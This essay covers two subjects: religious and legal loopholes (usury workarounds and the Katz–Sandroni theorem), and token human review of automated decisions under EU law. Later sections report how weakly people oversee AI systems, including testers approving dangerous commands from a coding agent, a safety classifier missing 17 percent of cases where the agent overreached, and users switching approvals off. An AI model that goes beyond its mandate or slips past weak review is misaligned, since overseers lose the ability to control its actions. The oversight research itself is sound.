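These examples are good evidence that loopholes can exist without a faulty text, but bad drafting could still be one cause among several. Human authorities made many of the rabbinic rules, and a lender could exploit a gap in one of them without believing that God had made a mistake. A believer may also think God intended the permission he relies on. If God allowed trade and forbade riba, a bank that buys and resells a car can claim to be following both rules.

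### The Katz and Sandroni theorem

Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, trace loopholes to the structure of law. They treat a legal system as a function L that takes a set of available options B and returns L(B), the options a person may lawfully choose. An act can be legal in one set and illegal in another, so people can change whether it is legal by changing the available options, without lying or breaking any rule.

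One method is to remove options, which Katz and Sandroni call manipulation by contraction. Suppose a man under deadly attack can kill his attacker, let himself be killed or escape. If he can escape, the law forbids him to kill. If he can't escape, he may kill or die. Someone who wants to kill an enemy can therefore arrange for the enemy to attack him in a place with no way out.

The opposite method, manipulation by expansion, makes an illegal option legal by adding other options. Suppose a fraudulent owner sells the same land to Ann, then Ben, then Carl. Ann fails to record her purchase. Ben records his but knew about hers, so she beats him. Carl records after Ben, so he loses to Ben, but he did not know about Ann's purchase, so he beats her. If only Ann and Carl go to court, Ann loses. But if the court would award her the land in a three-way dispute, she can win by bringing Ben into the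 case.

Katz and Sandroni prove that a legal system is immune to both methods if and only if it ranks all possible options on one scale and permits the highest-ranked available options and no others. Formally, there must be a score u such that option x is legal in a set of available options B exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in B. The theorem restates a result about rational choice that the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1971.

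The self-defence case shows the problem with ranking options on a single scale. When the victim can escape, kill the attacker or let himself be killed, escaping and dying are both legal, so they share the top score, say 2, and killing gets 1. If he can't escape, dying still scores higher than killing, so the law would require him to die. Raising killing to 2 would let him kill the attacker even when he could escape. Lowering dying to 1 would solve both problems, but it would make it an offence to let himself be killed when he could escape.

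Katz and Sandroni argue that no reasonable legal system can use such a scale, because the law has to weigh harm to one person against harm to others. Suppose a gang orders a man to help rob a bank. If the gang threatens him with severe pain, he may either help or endure the pain. If it threatens only to destroy his manuscript, he must refuse and lose the manuscript. If he had to choose between the pain and losing the manuscript, the law would allow either, because the choice would affect nobody else. On a single scale, helping would rank equal to enduring the pain, and enduring the pain equal to losing the manuscript, so helping would have to rank equal to losing the manuscript. But the law requires him to lose the manuscript rather than help, and most people would want it to.

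Combining several principles causes similar trouble in voting, which is where Katz found the idea. *Legal Loopholes and Voting Paradoxes* (2018) retells his story of a law faculty that was about to fine professors €100 a day for marking exams late. Two-thirds of the faculty preferred this fine to none. One opponent proposed voting first on whether to raise it to €1,000. A third of the faculty wanted the higher fine, and another third wanted no fine but thought that any fine should be severe. Together they passed the amendment. A different majority then rejected the €1,000 fine, so the professors paid nothing, even though everyone had voted sincerely and consistently.

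Legal doctrines can behave like those voters. Katz and Sandroni prove that even if each doctrine ranks the options consistently, combining doctrines can produce law that is open to manipulation by both methods. This holds for any way of combining doctrines that follows them where they agree, as long as there are at least three options.

Katz and Sandroni mention religious rules only briefly and leave a full account to later work. Some religious workarounds fit their model well. Katz describes how Jesuits advised a man to avoid the ban on duelling by letting his opponent know where he would be walking, so that when the opponent took up position there, the fight would become self-defence. Similarly, if a Jew may use grama only to prevent a loss, he can gain that permission by allowing a situation to develop in which he faces a loss.

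Murabaha fits the paper's argument less easily, because the loan at 6 percent stays forbidden and the customer chooses a different, lawful transaction that costs her the same. An appendix to the paper covers cases in which two routes lead to the same result but only one is lawful at every step. Applying it to murabaha requires first judging that the results are the same, which Usmani would deny because the bank bears an owner's risk in a murabaha. The theorem therefore explains why a law with several principles will have workarounds, but we can't use it to determine whether murabaha is one.

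### Why anti-evasion rules fall short

Legislators often respond with rules against evasion. Courts may look at the substance of an act rather than its form, or ask whether someone intended to avoid the law. In the self-defence case, such a rule would forbid the man to kill if he had earlier given up a chance to escape. Katz and Sandroni point out that he can then plan further ahead and choose a place that never had an exit. If the rule covers that choice too, he can prepare earlier still. Debtors similarly move assets to favoured creditors long enough before bankruptcy that the courts will not undo the transfer.

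The Sabbath timer has the same structure, because a family sets it on Friday afternoon, before the Sabbath begins. A rabbi who banned Friday's preparations would have to consider banning Thursday's, and eventually he would be regulating the whole week.

Katz and Sandroni prove that a law is completely safe from this kind of planning only if it makes every act legal or illegal regardless of the alternatives. In their example, a criminal threatens to reveal a man's secrets unless he opens his safe. The man destroys the key, and the criminal becomes murderously violent. Under a law that nobody could evade, the man could not kill to save himself, because killing was illegal while he could still open the safe. Such a law would have to abolish self-defence, duress and necessity as excuses. A religious equivalent would forbid all credit sales, or all work that continues into the Sabbath, including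 the lamp lit on Friday.

The authors accept that anti-evasion rules can reduce manipulation, but they object that these rules make the law less responsive to circumstances and that the benefit is hard to identify. They argue that without one overall ranking, a court will struggle to say which "greater purpose" a manoeuvre defeats.

Katz's earlier *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) goes further, concluding that a lawyer who exploits a loophole no more deserves criticism than a shrewd parliamentarian does. The theorem does not support this, because it shows only that any reasonable law will have some loopholes, not that a particular one must stay open or that using it is innocent. A colleague who blocked the €100 fine so he could keep marking late has broken no rule of procedure, but his students may still think badly of him.

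A law with no single purpose can still have purposes clear enough to decide many cases. The rabbis did not need to rank every possible act to forbid the lender's sale and repurchase of grain and allow the farmer's gift to his grown son. The academies that prohibited organised tawarruq left ordinary credit sales alone. Such rulings move the boundary without removing it, so people will look for new devices just beyond it and critics will always have more to assess, though their work is still worthwhile.

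### The triple contract and the end of the Christian ban

Christians once banned interest, which they called usury, and had their own workarounds for the ban. According to Decock's *In Defense of Commercial Capitalism* (2012), the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas drew much the same line between loans and partnerships as Jewish and Islamic jurists. A lender could ask only for his money back, while an investor could take a share of the profit because he still owned the money and bore the risk of losing it.

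The triple contract started from such a partnership. In Decock's example, an investor puts 100 guilders into a merchant's business. He insures the capital for 5 guilders a year and sells his uncertain profit for a fixed 10 guilders a year. His capital is now guaranteed and he nets 5 guilders a year, the same as from a loan at 5 percent.

If outsiders insured the capital and bought the profit, the merchant was still in a different position from a borrower. If the goods sank at sea, the insurer would replace the 100 guilders and the merchant would owe nothing. But the merchant could also insure the capital and buy the profit himself, and he then owed the investor 105 guilders at the end of the year whether the goods arrived or sank. The version with outsiders passes the real-possibility test as far as the merchant is concerned, but the version between two people fails it.

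A share in a venture, plus protection against its losses, minus the right to its gains, is equivalent to a fixed debt. Economists now call this put-call parity. *Put-call parity, the triple contract, and approaches to usury in medieval contracting* (2015) argues that medieval merchants and clerics understood this at least intuitively, and that merchants exploited ambiguity about who owned the money. An investor who has given up both the gains and the losses owns the capital in little more than name.

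The contract suited people who had savings but no business experience, such as widows, orphans, priests and notaries, and it also suited bankers. The Fuggers of Augsburg, one of Europe's richest banking families, spent heavily on theologians after a scandal in 1509 over a cardinal's deposit, according to Legal Cheek's *Meet the Fuggers and their lawyers who masterminded the deal structure*. Their best-known defender was Johannes Eck, a German theologian who argued for the contract in Bologna in 1515, at a meeting the family had called.

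Eck conceded that partners naturally share both profits and losses, but he argued that the only essential part of a partnership was that people contribute something to a common goal, so the parties could change the rest by agreement. He added that no law expressly forbade the triple contract, and that the merchant was glad to pay 5 percent because he hoped to earn far more. In Eck's view, if the parties intended a triple contract and not a loan, they had not committed usury.

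Decock notes that most merchants and investors never wrote three contracts. They recorded that one had "consigned" money to the other, and sympathetic theologians presumed that the parties had meant to make all three. A widow's deposit in Lisbon could count as a partnership, an insurance policy and a sale even if she had never heard of any of them. The heter iska at least requires a document, and its critics can ask whether the manager could prove a loss under its terms.

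Conrad Summenhart, the Tübingen theologian whose analysis Eck adopted, worked out how the contract could be lawful but advised against allowing it. He reasoned that other people could not see the parties' intentions and so would suspect usury, and that causing such scandal was itself a sin. The Spanish theologian Domingo de Soto rejected the contract outright because he thought profit had to come with ownership and risk.

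In 1586 Pope Sixtus V sided with the critics in his bull *Detestabilis avaritia*, which condemned partnerships that guaranteed one partner's capital and promised him a fixed return. Many theologians read it narrowly, and the practice survived. Leonardus Lessius, a Jesuit who advised the merchants of Antwerp, published a long defence of the triple contract in 1605.

Lessius compared what each side gave up. The investor lost the use of his cash and the chance to earn the 10 or 12 percent a capable merchant could make with it. He still faced a risk, because the merchant's guarantee was worthless if the merchant went bankrupt. The merchant gave up little. He would have been trading anyway, and the extra money improved his reputation and let him buy in bulk. Lessius concluded that a fixed return of about 6 percent could be fair.

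This is a sensible account of why people pay for capital, but it justifies more than Lessius needed, because an ordinary lender also gives up the use of his cash and may lose it if the borrower fails. Once theologians accepted these as reasons for a fixed return, they had little reason left to object to interest on a business loan. Decock concludes that the triple contract and the doctrine of implicit intention undermined the usury ban.

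Other factors also weakened the ban on charging interest. Theologians had long allowed lenders compensation for losses caused by a loan, many Protestants accepted moderate interest, and secular governments legalised it. Pope Benedict XIV restated the ban in 1745, but in the 1820s and 1830s Vatican offices told confessors not to trouble people who lent at the legal rate, provided the lenders were willing to obey any later ruling from Rome. No later ruling revived the ban, and in 1917 the Church's code of law accepted legal interest. The Church stopped enforcing the ban without declaring the earlier teaching wrong.

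### Why the Jewish and Islamic bans survived

Observant Jews still sign the heter iska, and Islamic banks still arrange sales in place of loans. Workarounds alone cannot explain the difference from Christianity, since all three religions had them and some were nearly identical. Both Jewish and Christian sources describe a partnership with guaranteed capital, and Katz and Sandroni point out that Christians also used the double sale, under the name *mohatra*.

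The economist Jared Rubin proposed a political explanation in *Institutions, the Rise of Commerce and the Persistence of Laws* (2011). He argues that early Muslim rulers depended more on religious authorities for legitimacy than rulers in western Europe did. A Muslim ruler who openly permitted interest would have risked losing that support, so he had a reason to leave the ban alone. Merchants expected no change and used devices that complied with its wording. European rulers had other sources of legitimacy and could permit interest when commerce made it worthwhile. The Church relaxed its ban after both governments and its own members had come to ignore it.

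Rubin's account explains why similar devices could prepare the way for repeal in Europe but make it less urgent in the Middle East. It explains less about the Jewish ban, because for most of the period Jews had no rulers of their own whose legitimacy was at stake. The Jewish ban was also easier to keep, since it left Jews free to lend to and borrow from outsiders at interest.

Religious organisation may matter as much as politics. *Toward Islamo-Christian Business Ethics* (Bergida, 2020) compares the sources of authority behind the two bans. Catholics have a central teaching office, while Sunni Muslims rely on the Qur'an, reports about the Prophet and four schools of law. Rome could therefore end enforcement by instructing confessors. No Muslim or Jewish body has comparable power. When the al-Azhar institute approved fixed returns on deposits in 2002, other jurists rejected its ruling.

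Another rival explanation is identity. *Of Religion and Redemption* (Baele, Farooq and Ongena, 2012) quotes Khan, who argues that Islamic banking strengthens "a distinctly Islamic identity" by giving Islamic names to transactions that are conventional in practice. This would help explain why the industry grew in the late twentieth century, long after conventional banks had reached most Muslim countries. It would also mean that a ban can revive without changing much about how money moves. The same might be true of a heter iska on the wall of an Israeli bank, though most customers may never notice it.

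These explanations are compatible, and with only three religions to compare, historians cannot easily tell how much each one explains. Rubin's explanation is the most fully developed for the medieval period, and the argument from identity seems stronger for the modern period.

### Default on Islamic loans in Pakistan

If a workaround changed only the wording of a contract, people should behave the same way under either version. Baele and colleagues tested this with Pakistan's official credit register. They followed 152,730 business loans from 40 banks between April 2006 and December 2008 and counted a loan as in default once a payment was 90 days late. About 5 percent of their monthly observations were of Islamic loans. Murabaha was the most common type, and fewer than 3 percent of the Islamic loans involved real sharing of profit and loss.

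In an average month, 0.5 percent of Islamic loans went into default, compared with 0.9 percent of conventional ones. The borrowers and contracts differed in other ways, so the researchers estimated the hazard rate, the chance that a loan still in good standing would default in the following month. The headline result is that the hazard for Islamic loans was less than half that for conventional loans, but the size of the gap depended on the comparison:

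| Comparison | Hazard for Islamic loans, relative to conventional |
|---|---|
| Loans of similar type, allowing for the borrower's size, region and industry | About two-thirds |
| Short-term secured murabaha and similar conventional loans to the same borrower | Just over half |
| Loans to the same borrower from the same bank | About one-fifth |

Where the register recorded a rate, it was on average about two percentage points higher on Islamic loans, so lower borrowing costs do not seem to explain the result. The treatment of late payers does not obviously explain it either, because penalties on Islamic loans go to charity, which might have made banks slower to impose them and borrowers less afraid of paying late.

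The researchers suspect that religion played a part. The gap widened during Ramadan, when the hazard for Islamic loans fell by more than half a second time. In big cities, Islamic loans also performed relatively better where religious parties had won more votes. A devout owner may feel that breaking an Islamic contract is a religious wrong as well as a commercial one.

The one-fifth figure may partly reflect which loans borrowers chose to pay first. If a company has one loan of each kind and enough cash to pay only one, its owner might pay the Islamic loan and neglect the other. Islamic loans would then look safer, although the number of defaults would be the same. Consistent with this, among loans from banks that offered both kinds, the conventional loans of borrowers who had both were the most likely to default. Borrowers with only Islamic loans still defaulted less than those with only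 conventional ones, but they may have been more reliable to begin with.

Baele and colleagues had no measure of individual borrowers' faith. They knew only how districts voted for religious parties. Ramadan fell in September and October in all three years, so a seasonal effect is possible. The study is good evidence that borrowers treated the two kinds of loan differently, but weaker evidence of why they did.

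### An experiment in Jordan

An experiment avoids some of these problems because chance decides who receives which offer. For *To Borrow or Not to Borrow* (2017), Karlan, Osman and Shammout worked with Tamweelcom, a Jordanian lender that makes small loans and was preparing to offer Islamic ones. Between February and August 2015, according to CGAP's *Understanding Demand for Sharia Compliant Loans* (2016), its marketers approached people in markets and residential areas and found 6,037 willing to hear about a loan. A tablet chose one of eight sales pitches at random for each person.

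Some people were offered only a conventional loan for household goods at 1.9 percent a month, while others were offered only a sharia-compliant loan with a murabaha fee of 1.9 percent a month, for the same amounts and periods. In the conventional-loan group, 18.4 percent applied on the spot, compared with 22.0 percent in the Islamic-loan group. A later version of the study, Karlan, Osman and Shammout's *Increasing Financial Inclusion in the Muslim World* (2020), estimates that this effect is equal to that of cutting the interest rate by 10 percent.

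Other pitches offered both loans and varied the price of the Islamic one. About three-quarters of people preferred the Islamic loan even when it cost 2.2 percent a month and the other cost 1.9. The researchers could not politely ask people how religious they were, so they asked whether they watched religious television, and about 80 percent did. When the Islamic loan's monthly fee rose by 0.1 percentage points, the share preferring it fell by 3.5 points among viewers and 7.5 points among everyone else.

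Religious objections were real but less common than people claimed. Karlan and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for refusing each loan and estimated that surveys overstate religious objections to conventional credit by a third. Some people apparently cite religion when they would have refused the loan anyway.

The experiment measured only applications. Regulatory delays held up the Islamic product, so the lender made no loans to the people who had applied for it, and the experiment couldn't test whether they would have repaid. The two loans also had different brand names. A separate test found that the familiar name on the conventional loan attracted slightly more applicants than the new name, so the names probably didn't produce the result. But customers may have trusted an Islamic lender more, expected it to approve them more readily, or wanted to look pious in front of the marketer.

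The terms of the contracts did differ, at least on paper. J-PAL's *Increasing Financial Inclusion among Religious Individuals in Jordan* explains that for an Islamic loan the lender would pay the shop directly, while a conventional borrower would receive the money. But the marketers mentioned this only if someone asked, and Karlan and colleagues report that people asked for more details only a handful of times. Naming a government board, a local imam or the bank's own board as the authority behind the loan had no detectable effect on applications. J-PAL's summary suggests that Islamic microcredit was too new in Jordan for customers to have learned which certifiers to trust.

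Defenders of Islamic finance can read the Jordanian results as evidence that the ban still influences what people will sign and how much they will pay. Critics can point out that these customers responded to the words "sharia-compliant" without finding out what the lender would own or risk. If most customers behave this way, a lender that saves money by skipping the purchase from the shop may lose very few of them, and someone else will have to press lenders to keep the sale real.

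## Human sign-off on automated decisions since 1978

A customer of an Islamic lender can ask whether the bank bought the goods, but a rejected loan applicant usually cannot see whether a person considered the application or only confirmed a computer's result. Since 1978, European lawmakers have tried to protect such applicants by restricting the decisions that computers make alone.

### From "sole basis" to "solely"

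France adopted an early rule of this kind in January 1978, after a newspaper revealed a government plan to link citizens' files through a single identity number. Article 2 of its data-protection law barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour on automated processing that profiled their personality. But government offices and private companies could use such a profile, as long as it was not the sole basis of their decision.

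The European Union chose the weaker version for its data-protection directive of 1995. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing that evaluated things such as their work, creditworthiness or conduct. The European Commission, which drafted the directive, had warned in 1992 that computer results look objective, so a human decision-maker may give them too much weight and abdicate his own responsibility. The drafters thus knew that a person could be present without really deciding, but the adopted text still made the right depend on the word "solely".

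The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, kept the word "solely". Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

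The obvious way around this wording is to add a person who approves the decisions. Article 22 applies if a lender sends out its model's refusals automatically, but if an officer clicks "confirm" first, the lender can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that the article does not apply. The click takes a second and need not change any outcome. If the lender's argument is right, the applicant is worse off than under full automation, because he loses the right to demand that a person look at his case.

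### How regulators and judges answered token review

The EU's national data-protection authorities rejected that argument before the GDPR took effect. In joint guidance finalised in February 2018, they said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the computer's profile without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The review has to be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities looked beyond the form of the approval, as Ibn al-Qayyim did with sales.

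The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes the case of four Uber drivers who lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of them. Uber said it had reviewers, but it had not heard the drivers or shown that the reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

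In related cases, drivers for Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola wanted to know how the platforms' systems affected their work. The same court ordered both companies to disclose personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems. Drivers need this information because a deactivation notice does not show whether anyone read the file. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Article 22 with an 825 million euro fine against Uber.

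Another version of the workaround splits the decision between two companies. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay, and banks use it when they decide on loans. After a bank turned down a woman's application, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only an outline of its method and said the bank had made the decision. But the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so neither company could be made to explain it.

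In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed that gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all applications for consumer loans. Under the EU ruling, a bank employee's signature does not protect the agency if it nearly always follows the score. The ruling leaves open how closely decisions must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it, and a careful loan officer would also agree with an accurate score most of the time.

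The EDPS, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It advises organisations to presume that a decision is automated when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, though it offers this as good practice and not as a legal interpretation. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers formally decided what happened to each suspect but often followed the tool. Another is the algorithm that standardised British exam grades in 2020 and gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

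Britain has since put the regulators' idea into legislation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers may specify what counts as meaningful. The Act also lets organisations fully automate significant decisions in many more cases, provided that they offer safeguards such as a human review on request. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender therefore has less to gain from a token signature than before, because the test is stricter and the lender needs the signature less often.

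### Article 14 and the changes of 2026

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. When police use certain systems to identify people by faces or other biometric features, at least two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

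In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Schwemer and Koivisto object that Article 14 assumes almost superhuman overseers, who can monitor, interpret and intervene in systems they may not fully understand. They also think EU law has never explained what human involvement is supposed to add. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but Article 14 at least names the failure it is meant to prevent, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

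These duties were due to apply to many systems in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess credit or job applications, have until 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because technical standards and guidance were late.

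In November 2025, the Commission proposed a second package of amendments, which would change the GDPR and is still under negotiation. At present, if a person could have made a decision just as effectively, that can count against a company's claim that a contract made automation necessary. Under the proposal, the human alternative would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the new wording to the Uber case. They concluded that Uber could have defended automated fraud detection as necessary even though its staff could have decided instead.

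The member states seem to have resisted this change. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council compromise text appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* summarises the position's main points on personal data, AI training, cookies and security incident reporting, and mentions no change to Article 22. Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, so the 2018 wording still applies.

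The Commission's proposal would also give employers broader grounds to refuse requests for personal data, for instance if a worker wants the data as evidence in an employment dispute. The drivers in Amsterdam used such requests. This change may matter just as much for sign-off, because a strict test of meaningful review does little for people who cannot find out how the review was done.

### One override in 170, and 1.2 seconds per claim

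Two cases from the last decade show how far human review in practice can depart from the review described in law, although neither involved the kind of AI in use today.

In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk asked a set list of questions, and software used the answers to assign a profile, which determined what help the person could receive. People in the third profile were eligible for very little. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group in Warsaw, reported that they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. Clerks had little time, feared having to justify a change to their superiors and tended to see the computer as objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018, and the government then abandoned it.

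At the American health insurer Cigna, software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnoses Cigna had approved for it, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and that patients had already received their treatment.

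The Cigna case is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the Polish one. Polish clerks who rarely changed a profile may still have considered each one, and some may have thought the software was right. But no doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Cigna could argue that comparing two codes doesn't require reading the file, but then the doctor's signature added nothing to what the software had done.

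### What an agreement rate can hide

A hypothetical example shows why overrides alone prove little. Suppose a reviewer in a benefits office confirms or rejects 300 recommendations a day, which gives her 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. The machine is wrong in 2 percent of cases, or six errors a day and 30 in a five-day week. She catches one error in ten and never overturns a correct recommendation. The table compares her with two colleagues who have the same workload.

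| Reviewer | Agreement with the machine | Errors caught per week | Errors approved per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 100% | 0 | 30 |
| Catches one error in ten | 99.8% | 3 | 27 |
| Catches every error | 98% | 30 | 0 |

The useless reviewer and the perfect one have agreement rates only two percentage points apart. A manager who saw only that someone agreed with the machine 98 percent of the time could not tell that this reviewer was perfect, because a fourth colleague who rejected six recommendations a day at random would have the same rate. That colleague would catch an error only about once every eight days and would reject nearly six correct recommendations a day.

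Agreement rates therefore have to be compared with how often the machine is right. Poland's override rate of 0.58 percent would have been reasonable if the software had been wrong about one person in 170. Such a low error rate seems unlikely for a short questionnaire about someone's prospects of finding work, but the override rate alone does not rule it out.

A better measure is how reviewers respond to errors that someone else already knows about. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment that gave each student eight AI suggestions about a proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The researchers could then count how many flawed suggestions the students accepted and test whether having to justify each choice in writing made a difference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommends that offices train reviewers on cases known to be wrong and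 audit a sample of the decisions on which reviewer and machine agreed.

Weak review can also be expensive. In this example, the benefits office pays for 40 hours of work a week and gets three corrections, or one for every 13 hours. If the office could instead pick out the 60 most doubtful cases each day, the reviewer would have eight minutes for each. If those cases contained half the errors, she would see three errors a day, and catching two of them would mean ten corrections a week. However, the other 240 cases each day would go through without a signature, and those decisions would plainly be automated under Article 22.

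### Approvals in a coding agent

The largest recent body of data on sign-off comes from software development. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes and runs programs, and in its manual mode it asks the user to approve commands that might do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reported that the figure was 97 percent by August 2026.

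As in the benefits office, that figure alone is ambiguous. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful user would approve too. It also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. Users evidently do object to what the agent proposes to do next, but they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how well they notice danger.

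Anthropic tested that separately with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier that judges whether each command is safe blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

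The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But the stakes were low throughout the session, so they cannot easily explain why the testers did so much worse towards the end. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing the user's approval with the classifier as the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026.

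Many users had already found their own way to avoid approving commands, even as a formality. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had created a standing rule that let the agent run practically any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

How the classifier compares with a human reviewer depends on how careful the person would have been. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent overreached. Anthropic conceded that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards. It still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

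### Explanations, effort and experience

A field experiment led from Harvard Business School casts doubt on whether reviewers judge more carefully when the machine gives its reasons, as many proposals for better oversight assume. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real entries to a competition for health projects. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

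*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 decisions. People who saw the AI's advice were 19 percentage points more likely to side with it, especially when it recommended rejection. Their decisions were also better than those of people working alone, judged against expert assessments. Adding explanations to the recommendations made people more compliant but did not improve their decisions further.

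A newer version of the study is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with explanations did not. Screeners who read a persuasive case for rejection checked less for themselves and rejected more entries that a panel of experts would have advanced.

This experiment is unusually informative because it had a comparison group. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, reports that about 75 percent of screeners' decisions agreed with the AI when they saw its advice, compared with 54 percent when they did not. More than half of the decisions would therefore have matched the AI's without the advice, and an auditor who looked only at the 75 percent would have greatly overestimated the AI's influence.

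*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study, tracked mouse clicks as a sign of how closely people examined the material. More encouragingly, when the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds, people who engaged more deeply were more likely to override it. The causation could run either way, since someone who already doubts a recommendation will probably click around to check it. Expertise made no clear difference to how much people followed the AI.

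The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. An approval screen with a single "confirm" button and a long form for objections also makes it more work to object than to approve. So does requiring reasons only from reviewers who disagree, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for reasons when they agree as well.

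The evidence is mixed on whether experience makes people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the American military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the general public. Both rates are far below that of Anthropic's testers, who approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the gap is a reason not to quote any one figure as the rate at which people defer to machines.

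Reviewers sometimes avoid learning why an AI made a prediction. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real loans of $10,000 using an AI's predictions. When explanations revealed that the AI was penalising women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A bank could still truthfully say that the explanations had been available to its loan officers.

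### When review helps

Other studies have found people correcting machines, or at least not deferring to them. In 2020 De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied workers who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made the county's risk tool display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and other records to judge by.

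Judges don't seem to defer much either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, reports that the first randomised field trial of risk scores, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect on the main outcomes. That is disappointing for anyone who hoped the scores would improve decisions, but the review concludes that the available evidence does not suggest judges use them as a shortcut. It calls for longer studies, because judges may override the scores less often as they get used to them.

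The way an AI system offers help can affect how well people decide. Researchers at Harvard's engineering school found that people often accept a wrong suggestion even when they could have decided correctly alone, according to Harvard SEAS. They then built a system that learns when to help a particular user and how much. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* reports that in online experiments with more than 1,000 participants, the system improved the joint performance of person and machine more than the usual kinds of AI support. In another study, described by Digital Health Insights, explanations did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, but they did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which can help them recognize when to ask a colleague.

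A simpler change is to have the reviewer record her own judgment before she sees the machine's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this, along with workloads that leave time to think and an assurance that overriding the machine will not damage a reviewer's career. In the hypothetical benefits office, recording judgments first would mean deciding 300 cases a day from scratch, which would lose most of the time the machine was supposed to save. An office could do it for a random sample of cases to find out how often its reviewers' independent judgments differ from the machine's.

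### The author on video

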